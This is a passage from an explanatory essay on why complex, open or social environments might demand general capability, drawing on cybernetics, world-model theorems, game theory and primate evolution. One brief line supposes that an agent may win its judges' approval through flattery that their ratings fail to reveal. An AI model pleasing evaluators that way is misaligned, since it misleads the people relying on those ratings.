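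The proposal is still far from a usable scale. Doctor and colleagues want a single final value but give no formula for combining the parts, and any formula would have to weight heterogeneity relative to size. They also leave open whether tasks in more complex domains are always harder or only harder on average.

### Environments that nobody can list

All these measures are hard to apply to an environment like a country. Nobody can list its states or the actions open to its government, which include laws that no one has thought of yet. Without those lists, a planning algorithm has no table to use, so nobody can state the problem whose complexity class the theory describes.

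Measuring an environment's description length requires an exact program for the environment, but even with one, no general procedure can compute its Kolmogorov complexity. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and it may be impossible to tell whether some of those will ever stop running. Researchers can only approximate Kolmogorov complexity, for example with file-compression software. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the Legg–Hutter measure has the same problem, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

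Policy-based difficulty can be applied to more environments than the other measures. Hernández-Orallo points out that it doesn't require a full description of the environment, only a way for the agent to interact with it and a score. The environment could even contain people whose behaviour nobody can predict. But someone still has to specify what the agent can observe and do to write down the policies, and then run a great many of them. His smaller experiment tried 1,900 policies, which would take 7,600 years with a government if each policy ran for one four-year term.

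Doctor and colleagues list infinite sets of states and actions among their open questions. For tasks like governing, researchers have to use estimates based on how well people and AI systems perform.

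## Why a complex environment demands more capability, and when it does not

Explaining why a more complex environment should require broader capability would take two steps, even if complexity could be measured perfectly. The first is to show that greater complexity requires more capability, and the second is to show that more capability means more general capability. Research on control and on world models supports the first step under certain conditions, but the second needs a separate argument.

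### Matching responses to disturbances

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), stated the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law concerns regulators, which keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and an animal's body regulates its own. *Variety* is the number of different possibilities, such as how many disturbances might occur or how many responses the regulator can make.

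*Ashby Ch 11*, an online rewrite of the chapter on the law, reproduces a game that illustrates it. The regulator sees the disturbance before responding. The letters a, b and c are the outcomes.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose the regulator must produce outcome a every time. It can respond to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it can't produce a after disturbance 3. If α is its only response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. In this table, no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Whenever that is true, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

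If we measure variety in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, gives the law in this form:

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

Here $V(E)$ is the variety of the outcomes, $V(D)$ that of the disturbances and $V(R)$ that of the responses, while $K$ is *buffering*, the variety removed before the regulator acts. If $K$ is zero, eight disturbances (three bits) and two responses (one bit) leave at least four outcomes (two bits). Thick walls are an example of buffering, because they stop most changes in the weather from affecting a room. An environment can therefore vary enormously and still require few responses, if buffering removes most of the variation.

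A regulator with enough responses must also be able to choose the right one. In Ashby's game, choosing blindly produces outcome a only one time in three. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, adds that blind choice works less well as the variety of disturbances grows. A regulator facing more variety therefore needs more knowledge as well as more responses.

The law doesn't show that different responses require different abilities. A lift in a hundred-storey building needs a hundred responses, one for each floor, but a single rule covers them all: go to the floor whose button someone pressed.

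### Whether a regulator needs a model

Fourteen years later, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant tried to prove that regulators also need a particular kind of knowledge (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Their regulator sees the state of a system and responds to it, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. They call regulation successful if it makes the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of its unpredictability, as low as possible.

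Their proof considers a regulator that, in the same state, sometimes makes a response that leads to a common outcome and sometimes one that leads to a rarer outcome. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the first response. In an example from *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a regulator faces three equally likely states and, in one of them, chooses the second response half the time. It gets the common outcome five times in six, which leaves an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it always chose the first response in that state, it would get the same outcome every time and the entropy would be zero.

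An optimal regulator may choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby concede that such regulators are equally successful, but exclude them as unnecessarily complex. Each remaining regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system because it maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

That is a very weak sense of "model". The rule may assign the same response to every state, so a heater stuck at one setting could count as a model of the weather. Low entropy is also a poor standard of success, since a thermostat that always heats a room to 350°F meets it. The original proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's exact state, although *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers regulators with imperfect information. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry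 for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that such a permissive definition gives no evidence that an agent needs an internal model to act optimally.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original good regulator theorem with a proof that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensor readings change. These beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on how the observer interprets the system. The theorem is therefore compatible with the many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model, such as a Braitenberg vehicle that steers towards a lamp using two light sensors wired crosswise to two motors.

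In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the 1970 paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. In his version of the theorem, the regulator has limited memory and must fill it before learning which of many goals it will have. If the goals vary enough, the memory must contain everything the regulator has found out about the system's state. A variety of goals can therefore force an agent to have a real model when a single goal might not.

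### What an agent with many goals must know

The strongest result of this kind is from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025). *General agents contain world models* studies an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is irreversible.

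Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *goal depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The *failure rate* $\delta$ bounds how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth $n$.

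An observer who gives such an agent different goals and watches what it chooses can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability in the environment, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The table gives this bound for $P = 0.5$.

| Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
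| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

At depth 11, even a competent agent gives only a rough estimate of a probability of 0.5, somewhere between 0.26 and 0.74. The error bound of 0.71 is no constraint, because an estimate of that probability can't be off by more than 0.5. But at depth 1,001, the estimate is accurate to within 0.07 even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one. So an agent that can pursue very long goals at all must know its environment well.

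The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a lever works half the time. A robot must pull it ten times, and its first action commits it to getting either at most four successes or more than four. "More than four" has a 62% chance and "at most four" has 38%, so the robot should choose "more than four". If the dividing line moves from four to five, the chances are reversed and the robot should switch. The dividing line at which it switches shows roughly how often the lever works, and more pulls make the estimate more precise. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must make the same choices, because 38% is well below nine tenths of 62%.

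Rare events are an exception. If an event happens once in 1,000 attempts, the bound on the error in the agent's world model, at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, is about 0.005, nearly five times the event's probability. So the agent doesn't need to know whether the event can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all end after one step needs no world model. It has to know which action gives the best chance of success, but we can't infer from its choices how high that chance is.

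An experiment tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$, which suggests that the result doesn't require agents to be competent at every goal.

The size of the environment doesn't appear in the bound, but the bound applies to every transition. An environment with 20 states and five actions has up to 1,900 independent probabilities, and one with 200 states and the same five actions has up to 199,000. An agent that can handle many long goals must therefore know more in the larger environment, although regularities may let it store that knowledge compactly. This is good support for the claim that a more complex environment demands more capability.

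The theorem is weaker support for the whole argument about Go and government. It assumes an agent that can already achieve many goals and implies what that agent must know, but it doesn't show that a complex environment requires such an agent. "General" here also means able to pursue many goals in one environment, so an agent that could do nothing outside a 20-state maze would count as general. And the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains information about the environment, not that the agent plans with it.

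*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half, and it may see only part of the state. These changes make the estimate worse. For $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound at depth 101 rises from 0.07 to 0.12. The paper also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternatives are enough.

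The environment must still be finite and unchanging. Cifuentes admits that the result for partial observability is odd, because the goals refer to the true state and an agent may reach one without knowing it. Because the agent has unlimited time, the best policy for the test goals is to move almost entirely at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need any knowledge of the underlying world. The extension therefore gives only limited support for applying the result to environments where most of what matters is hidden.

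### Knowledge that designers can supply in advance

A system can become more capable without becoming more general. A better Go program contains more knowledge of Go, and its designers can prepare it for every game it will ever play because the rules are fixed and complete. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explains that success at such a task provides little evidence of general capability, because designers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. He distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire it, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced.

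In an open environment, designers don't know everything the system will encounter. A robot's makers can map one kitchen in detail, but not every kitchen where customers will use it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that an agent for many environments should learn reusable facts about objects and the effects of actions, then adapt them to each one. Richens and colleagues similarly expect an agent to need to learn some things while operating wherever nobody can model the environment well enough beforehand.

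A changing environment can also require causal knowledge. Suppose a warehouse alarm rings a bell and turns on a red light at the same time. A robot can plan without knowing whether the bell's circuit powers the light or the other way around. But if somebody disconnects the bell, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the light will still come on. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without causal knowledge, while earlier work by Richens and Everitt shows that adapting to enough changes requires it.

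Openness is therefore a better reason than size to expect a need for general capability, but it isn't sufficient. A spam filter faces new tricks every day and has to keep learning, yet it only sorts mail. An environment requires broad capability when its surprises are of many kinds and require different abilities.

### Simple rules in rich surroundings

Some researchers doubt even the first step, because simple rules can work well in complicated places. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant walking across a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but the complexity comes from the beach, since the ant is just heading roughly for home and going around whatever is in its way. Simon suggested that human behaviour might look complex for the same reason.

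The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings doesn't need to store a description of them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has collected many examples of people succeeding with simple rules, or *heuristics*. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by looking at it and running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, without calculating speed, spin or wind.

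Simple rules can even do better than complicated ones. One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples is dividing money equally among the available investments. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) estimated that a standard method of optimising a portfolio of 25 assets would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat this rule. When an environment is too uncertain to estimate accurately, a more complicated model can add more errors.

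A complex environment doesn't always demand much capability, but each of these rules suits a narrow purpose. The fielder's rule leads the fielder to the ball without predicting where it will land, so it doesn't help someone who needs to know the landing spot in advance. An agent with many purposes needs many rules and a way to choose among them. If it handles enough long goals, the world-model theorem applies to it however it works internally, and its rules together contain a model of the environment.

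Simon's view is also easier to reconcile with this than it first appears, because he suggested treating the knowledge in a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. A person can then be simple in Simon's sense and still know a great deal. A designer who wants a machine to do the same work has to supply that knowledge or enable the machine to learn it.

### Dividing a task among narrow systems

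Another objection is that even if a task needs many abilities, a separate system can supply each one. A hotel could replace its receptionist with a telephone menu, a billing program and a map on the wall. None of these would have general capability, but many guests would still get what they needed.

Dividing a task among narrower systems works if someone can list the sub-tasks in advance and they don't affect each other much. Ashby notes that bridge builders can ignore the atoms in a girder and treat it as a single unit, but only because of how girders happen to behave. A hotel's sub-tasks are harder to separate. A guest who complains about a bill may want a refund, a different room or only an apology, and the billing program can't determine which. Something has to work out what the guest wants and pass the request to the right system, which may require much of the breadth that the division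 was supposed to avoid. Planning for several agents who each see part of the situation can also be much harder than planning for one.

A collection of narrow systems fails when a guest asks for something none of them can do. Its designers can add another system, but a generally capable system can handle new tasks without being rebuilt. The objection is therefore strongest when the list of tasks is fixed. Even then, the collection needs a wide range of abilities, although no single part needs them all.

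### When there is only one goal

The world-model theorem assumes many goals, but a Go program has only one. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the theorem's result holds without that assumption. If an agent does well at goals whose best chance of success depends on just one transition, an observer can estimate that transition's probability accurately, however badly the agent does at other goals. For $P = 0.5$, a failure rate of 0.1 and depth 11, the paper's error bound is about 0.08, compared with 0.24 in the original theorem.

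An agent that buys things online has to know what the checkout button does but can be wrong about most other pages. Lu and colleagues expect such uneven knowledge to be normal. They prove that any imperfect agent that chooses actions by applying a fixed rule to the current state will do badly at some goal if goals can be arbitrarily deep.

An agent with a single goal thus needs to model only what is relevant to that goal. MuZero's learned model of Go, for example, predicts what MuZero needs to choose moves and doesn't have to reproduce the board. Ashby describes how to simplify a system by merging states, and one of his more extreme simplifications reduces an entire economy to two states, boom and slump. That might be enough for a shop deciding whether to hire an assistant. But keeping a hospital running depends on so many parts of its surroundings that having only that goal may simplify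 the model very little.

### Requiring general capability and producing it

An environment requires general capability if no narrow system can do well in it. It produces general capability if systems that train in it become more general. An environment can have either property without the other.

A fairly simple environment may produce more capability than it requires. The proof by Richens and colleagues requires only $n$ simple either-or goals for each transition, in an environment with no other agents. A system that learned to achieve them would, in principle, know enough to plan for any other goal in that environment, even without practice. Richens and colleagues suggest that this may be how broad abilities emerge in AI systems trained on varied tasks. But this knowledge wouldn't automatically transfer to a different environment.

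Language models begin with an even narrower task, predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. A program that only counts which words follow each other can do this moderately well. But Zhu points out that texts describe events, actions and their consequences, so a model can learn about these by predicting text. The task produces broad capability only when predictions must be accurate enough for such knowledge to help.

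A varied environment doesn't guarantee broad capability. A program that can't count can pass the dot test given to dolphins, so a system can be trained to the usual standard without learning to count.

An environment may also require abilities nobody could learn there from scratch. A system that started by acting at random in a hospital would do great harm, and it would learn slowly because the results of many decisions take months to appear. People who run hospitals mostly learned their skills elsewhere, at school, in junior jobs and in ordinary life.

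## What people add to an environment

People make a task more demanding to the extent that success depends on what they think, want and do. A Go program can win without knowing its opponent's plans, habits, moods or experience, so the presence of people doesn't by itself explain why a country seems more complex than a game of Go.

### Why a Go program can ignore its opponent's mind

Go is a two-player *zero-sum* game, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. A player in such a game can use the *minimax* rule, which is to find the worst result the opponent could cause for each option, then take the option whose worst result is best. In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that if the strategies are finite in number and both players may choose at random, one player can guarantee a certain average result and the other can stop them from exceeding it. In the earlier penalty example,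 Alice and Bob can each do this without knowing anything about the other. Alice's mix of shots guarantees her a 43% chance of scoring, and Bob can hold her to that by diving right 60% of the time.

Go involves no chance or hidden information, so its minimax strategy doesn't need random choices. If the rules exclude draws and endless repetition, one side can force a win from the first move against any opponent. Nobody knows the winning strategy, because computing it would take far too long.

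Self-play is a practical way to approach a minimax strategy. The system's copy can exploit weaknesses in its play, and training then tends to correct them. In a simple version, *fictitious play*, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and makes the best reply to those frequencies. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average behaviour approaches minimax play in two-player zero-sum games.

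Programs such as AlphaZero are not guaranteed to learn an unbeatable strategy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the new program. KataGo could defeat the best human players even though its strategy was not close to unbeatable.

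Ignoring the opponent can also waste opportunities. If Bob always dives left, Alice could score 70% of the time by always shooting right, but her safe strategy still gives her only 43%. The guarantee also depends on treating the opponent as an enemy. Dobrev (2012), in *The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems*, traces the minimax search of chess programs to the idea of a malevolent agent. That assumption is safe in Go, where an opponent who plays badly only improves the result. But a driver who assumed that everyone else wanted a collision would never drive. With three or more players, two can work together against the third, and the safe strategy may then guarantee very little.

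### Hidden intentions

People's actions depend on what they believe and want, and a single action rarely reveals either. Someone who takes an umbrella to work may expect rain or may be returning it to a colleague. Watching for longer usually helps, unless the person has a reason to mislead. Parts of a physical object can be hidden too, but people can hide what they believe and want on purpose. For example, a woman selling a bicycle might be willing to accept £150 but say that she can't go below £200. If buyers treat hesitation as a sign that the price can fall, she can learn not to hesitate.

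Sometimes a person hasn't formed an intention yet. A customer who comes into a shop for "a present" may have nothing in mind, and the shop assistant's suggestions help form the wish the assistant is trying to satisfy.

To guess people's intentions, an agent has to know what people commonly want, and they want many different things. A hotel guest who comes to the front desk at three in the morning may be ill, be locked out, have quarrelled with a spouse or have a flooded bathroom. A receptionist who knows only about bills and keys won't think of most of these.

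### Responses to the agent

People also change their behaviour in response to what an agent does. In 1989, Mexico City banned most cars from the roads one weekday a week, based on the last digit of the number plate. *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2008) found no evidence that the air had improved. The number of cars had increased, which suggests that some households bought a second car with a different plate. *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* (Grisogono, 2020) lists this kind of adaptation among the reasons complex problems are hard. Blocking what people want often prompts them to find another way to get it, so an approach that used to work may stop working.

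Economists know a related problem as the *Lucas critique*, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Governments were using past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the patterns in those data depend on what people expect, and that a new policy changes their expectations. For example, unemployment had often been lower when inflation was higher, so a government might try to create jobs by allowing more inflation. But the pattern existed partly because inflation had taken workers and firms by surprise. Once they expect inflation, they set wages and prices to match, and the extra jobs disappear, so a prediction based on the past pattern can be wrong even if the data are accurate.

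Even a prediction can change what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the journey time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. If the app forecasts $f$ minutes, the journey actually takes

$$t = 20 - b\,(f - 20)$$

minutes, where $b$ measures how strongly drivers react. Each day, the app uses the previous day's actual time as its forecast. If $b$ is 0.5 and the first forecast is 28 minutes, the journey takes 16 minutes that day, then 22, 19 and 20.5, and the forecasts settle at 20. If $b$ is 2, even a first forecast of 21 leads to journeys of 18, 24, 12 and 36 minutes, and the errors keep growing until the formula breaks down.

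Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining a predictor on the data it has influenced settles if people's reactions are weak enough, and the threshold depends on how errors are measured. In the traffic example, with squared errors, the threshold is $b = 1$. A stable prediction can still be bad. For example, if a bank charges certain borrowers more interest because it expects them to default, the interest may cause the defaults.

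Prediction can work less well when everybody does it. In the simulation in *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, agents competed for a resource by acting on forecasts that their own actions affected. Even a little forecasting made the system unlikely to settle down. A few forecasters among many simpler agents did better than those agents. But when an agent competed with many other forecasters, forecasting more got it less of the resource.

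Other living things also respond to what an agent does. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to drugs only after exposure to them, whereas people can respond to a policy as soon as someone announces it.

### People who are modelling the agent

*Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* explains that when two people act at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do before working out the best action. The other person's action depends on a similar guess. In the *level-k* model, one account of how people deal with this, they reason through only a few rounds of guessing.

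A guessing game illustrates the model. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. Random guesses would average 50, so someone who expects random guesses should pick 33. Someone who expects everybody to pick 33 should pick 22, and so on down to 0, the number perfect reasoners would all pick. But in experiments the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the average first guess was about 37, which made the winning number about 24. A player who reasoned perfectly and assumed that everyone else did too would have picked 0 and lost.

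Learning from experience doesn't always solve the problem. A *Bayesian* player starts with a set of hypotheses about the other players' strategies, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as the game goes on. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other if each gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are using. They said such beliefs contain a *grain of truth*.

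This condition is hard to meet. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, explain why with the game of matching pennies. Players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. Suppose each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. If B shows heads in six of ten turns, A should show heads for certain, and later switch to tails for certain if B starts showing more tails. So A doesn't show heads with a fixed probability, and neither does B. Responding sensibly to their beliefs makes each player behave in a way the other has ruled out.

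Adding hypotheses may not help, because the best response to the larger set can also lie outside it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency, since the set has to contain the best strategies of players whose beliefs are drawn from that same set.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructed such a set with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write that the 2016 version didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they offer a complete solution. Their set includes every strategy that a computer could carry out. No computer can run the oracle exactly. A computer can get as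 close as anyone likes, but there is no way to tell how close it has got. Consistent beliefs about other reasoners are therefore possible in principle, but the proof doesn't give agents a practical way to form them.

Foster and Young also prove that prediction can fail whatever the players believe at the start. In their version of the game, B buys A an ice cream cone if both players show heads, and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack. If A predicts that B will show tails, A shows tails too. But if B is also a good predictor, B expects this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong.

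Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other knows the probabilities. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127, then B's liking $u$ for each outcome would have to satisfy

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

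If tastes can vary continuously, the chance that B's tastes fit this equation exactly is zero. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead and any method of learning from observed actions. It shows that in slightly altered two-player zero-sum games where good play requires mixing all the available actions, at least one player will, with probability one, never learn to predict the other. According to the abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the predicted probabilities are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

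Wyeth and colleagues' work is consistent with this result. They prove that Bayesian players approach an equilibrium when the game is known. For unknown games, they use players who draw a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as if it were true. Unlike Foster and Young's players, these players aren't required to always take the action that looks best.

The theorem matters less for an agent that only has to do reasonably well. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads half the time comes close to breaking even without predicting anything, and when players use fictitious play, an outside observer can predict the long-run averages. So the theorem limits what any agent can know about another, but it doesn't show that dealing with people requires general capability.

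### People as complex as the agent

A person would be hard to model completely even if they paid no attention to the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than that world and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

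Emmy's difficulty is easy to see when her environment includes other people. If a complete description of one colleague takes up all of her memory, she has no room left for anything else, and describing ten colleagues would take ten times the memory she has. A complete description would also have to include any model the colleague has of Emmy.

Javed and Sutton (2024) call the general idea the *big world hypothesis*: in many problems, the agent is far smaller than its environment and has to act on a rough understanding of it. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, reports two of Javed and Sutton's arguments against the view that computers will grow until they can simulate the world. More computing power brings more detailed sensors, whose data are harder to simulate, and more complex agents. For example, simulating a game of Go against a beginner takes little more than random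 moves, but simulating one against AlphaZero takes a full model of its policy. Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that large neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) gives the big world hypothesis a mathematical form by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its environment. The environment is always larger than the agent, and the agent can't do as well if it stops learning. The second result depends on the paper's measure of success, which rewards behaviour that keeps becoming more complex while staying predictable from experience. One example of a suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that all follow one simple rule. It contains no people, so an environment can be too big for the agent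 to model even without them.

An agent also rarely needs a complete model of anyone. A player with a perfect minimax strategy could play against AlphaZero without knowing any of its policy, although simulating AlphaZero would require all of it. Someone booking a table for lunch needs to know whether a colleague is coming and what the colleague can't eat. The difficult part is deciding which few facts about a person matter for the task.

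### Conventions and language

People often need to make the same choice as each other, even when it matters little which choice they make. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. A system that learned to drive only with copies of itself, a method called self-play, might settle on the left and never crash in training, then crash on its first day in France, where people drive on the right. A job that involves ten such choices, each with two equally good options, has 1,024 possible combinations. Self-play may find a combination that works perfectly among the copies but differs from the one used by the people the system later joins.

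In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people living around New Haven, Connecticut, where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, where trains from New Haven arrive, and nearly all chose noon. Nothing about the booth makes it the best place to meet, and a stranger wouldn't arrive at that answer through intelligence alone.

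Language gives an agent an unlimited set of actions, since it could always produce another sentence. Words can also create actions that weren't available before. Once a manager says that Friday afternoons are now for training, for example, an employee can be late for training. The effect of a sentence also depends on who hears it. One employee may hear "Is this your final draft?" as a routine question, while another may hear it as harsh criticism.

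A conversation can also turn to almost any subject. A hotel guest may ask about a bill, then about a train strike, a nut allergy or where to propose marriage. Of everything people add to an environment, this range of subjects is probably the strongest reason an agent needs broad capability, because the subjects have little in common and nobody can list them in advance.

### People as judges

The rules of Go determine who has won, but people judge whether a haircut, a lesson or a speech was good, and they may not know what they wanted until they see the result. Groups, such as three colleagues choosing a restaurant, are even harder to satisfy.

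| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thai | Italian | Greek |
| Ben | Italian | Greek | Thai |
| Carl | Greek | Thai | Italian |

Two of the three prefer Thai to Italian, two prefer Italian to Greek, and two prefer Greek to Thai. Whichever restaurant they go to, a majority would rather have gone somewhere else. Grisogono adds that people disagree about how much each goal matters and change their minds, so working out what to aim for can itself be a complex problem.

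An agent can also influence the people who judge it. Flattery doesn't change the score in Go, but a consultant may please a client with either flattery or a good plan, and the client's rating won't necessarily show which it was.

### Evidence from evolution

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976) that apes need their intelligence for dealing with each other. He argued that they can solve laboratory problems much harder than any they seem to face in getting food, and that a social animal has to judge what others will do from evidence that keeps changing, partly because of its own actions. Grisogono describes how this could reinforce itself, because greater intelligence in a species makes its members harder for each other to deal with, which favours still more intelligence. This argument describes how evolution might work but doesn't test whether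 it happened that way.

In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates and found that those with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain tended to live in larger groups. He found no relationship between neocortex size and how much fruit they ate or how far they ranged. Extending the trend to humans gave the well-known figure of about 150 people in a natural group. But Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) found that the uncertainty around such an estimate ranges from 4 to 520 people by one method and from 2 to 336 by another.

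In *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) reached a different conclusion using a larger sample of more than 140 species. Fruit-eating primates had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eating ones of the same body weight. Fruit may be harder to find, since an animal has to remember where it grows and when it ripens. They found that group size didn't help predict brain size, but they measured the whole brain, while Dunbar's hypothesis is mainly about the neocortex.

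Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tried every combination of six common explanations for large brains on two sets of primate data. The apparent cause changed depending on which explanations they included, so they saw no good reason to favour any of the six.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018) used a mathematical model instead of comparing species. The model calculates how much energy a person should put into growing a brain, given the problems the brain has to solve. Its predictions best matched real human brains and bodies when 60% of those problems were ones individuals face alone in nature, 30% were ones groups face together in nature, and 10% were competition between groups. Competition between individuals contributed almost nothing. In the model, cooperation tended to make brains smaller because individuals could rely on each other's brains.

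The evidence no longer clearly supports the view that other group members were the hardest part of a primate's environment. Social life may still have played a role, and brain size is only a rough guide to ability.

### Whether people are the most complex part of an environment

People are easier to deal with than their complexity suggests, partly because they have goals. Dobrev points out that any world with several agents can also be described as a world with just one, in which everyone else is part of the environment, but that description is usually much more complicated. In noughts and crosses, it is much simpler for a player to suppose that someone is placing the noughts and wants to win than to look for a law that explains why a nought appears after every cross. Similarly, a man who knows that his wife wants to be home for dinner can often predict which train she will catch without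 knowing anything about her brain.

Norms and institutions make people even more predictable. Drivers can expect strangers to stop at red lights, and shoppers don't have to guess the lowest price a supermarket would accept. In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran a simulated market in which traders made random bids and offers but couldn't trade at a loss. The traders still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. An institution can therefore reduce the capability its participants need, although somebody has to design and maintain it.

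People can also help. A visitor looking for a patient in a hospital with 200 rooms would have to try about 100 doors on average, but a receptionist can tell them the room number. Drivers brake when someone else makes a mistake, and colleagues notice errors in each other's work. An agent that can ask for help may need less capability than one working alone, provided it can tell when to ask and understand the answer.

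Some physical systems are harder to predict than people. Nobody can say whether it will rain at noon three weeks from today, but most people can say whether the local school will be open then. Small errors in a weather forecast grow quickly. If they doubled every two days, they would be about a thousand times larger after 20 days. But a system that is hard to predict isn't always demanding, since someone who can't predict the rain can carry an umbrella.

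Complicated systems can be demanding even when no other person is involved. Grisogono describes experiments in which people tried to manage small computer-simulated worlds. These worlds had no opponent, but their delays and interconnections were enough to make them difficult. Most people did well at first, but then their actions had unintended consequences, and their attempts to fix these caused more problems. About 90% ended in lasting failure or catastrophe.

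The claim that people add more complexity than most other things is therefore best supported for tasks that involve understanding, persuading or satisfying people. During an operation, a surgeon deals with an extremely complicated body, but the patient is asleep, so the surgeon doesn't have to respond to their beliefs or wishes. When the surgeon explains the risks beforehand, the anatomy is the same, but the patient may be frightened, may have misunderstood a relative's diagnosis, or may refuse the operation because nobody else can look after their dog.

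## Experiments that add people to a task

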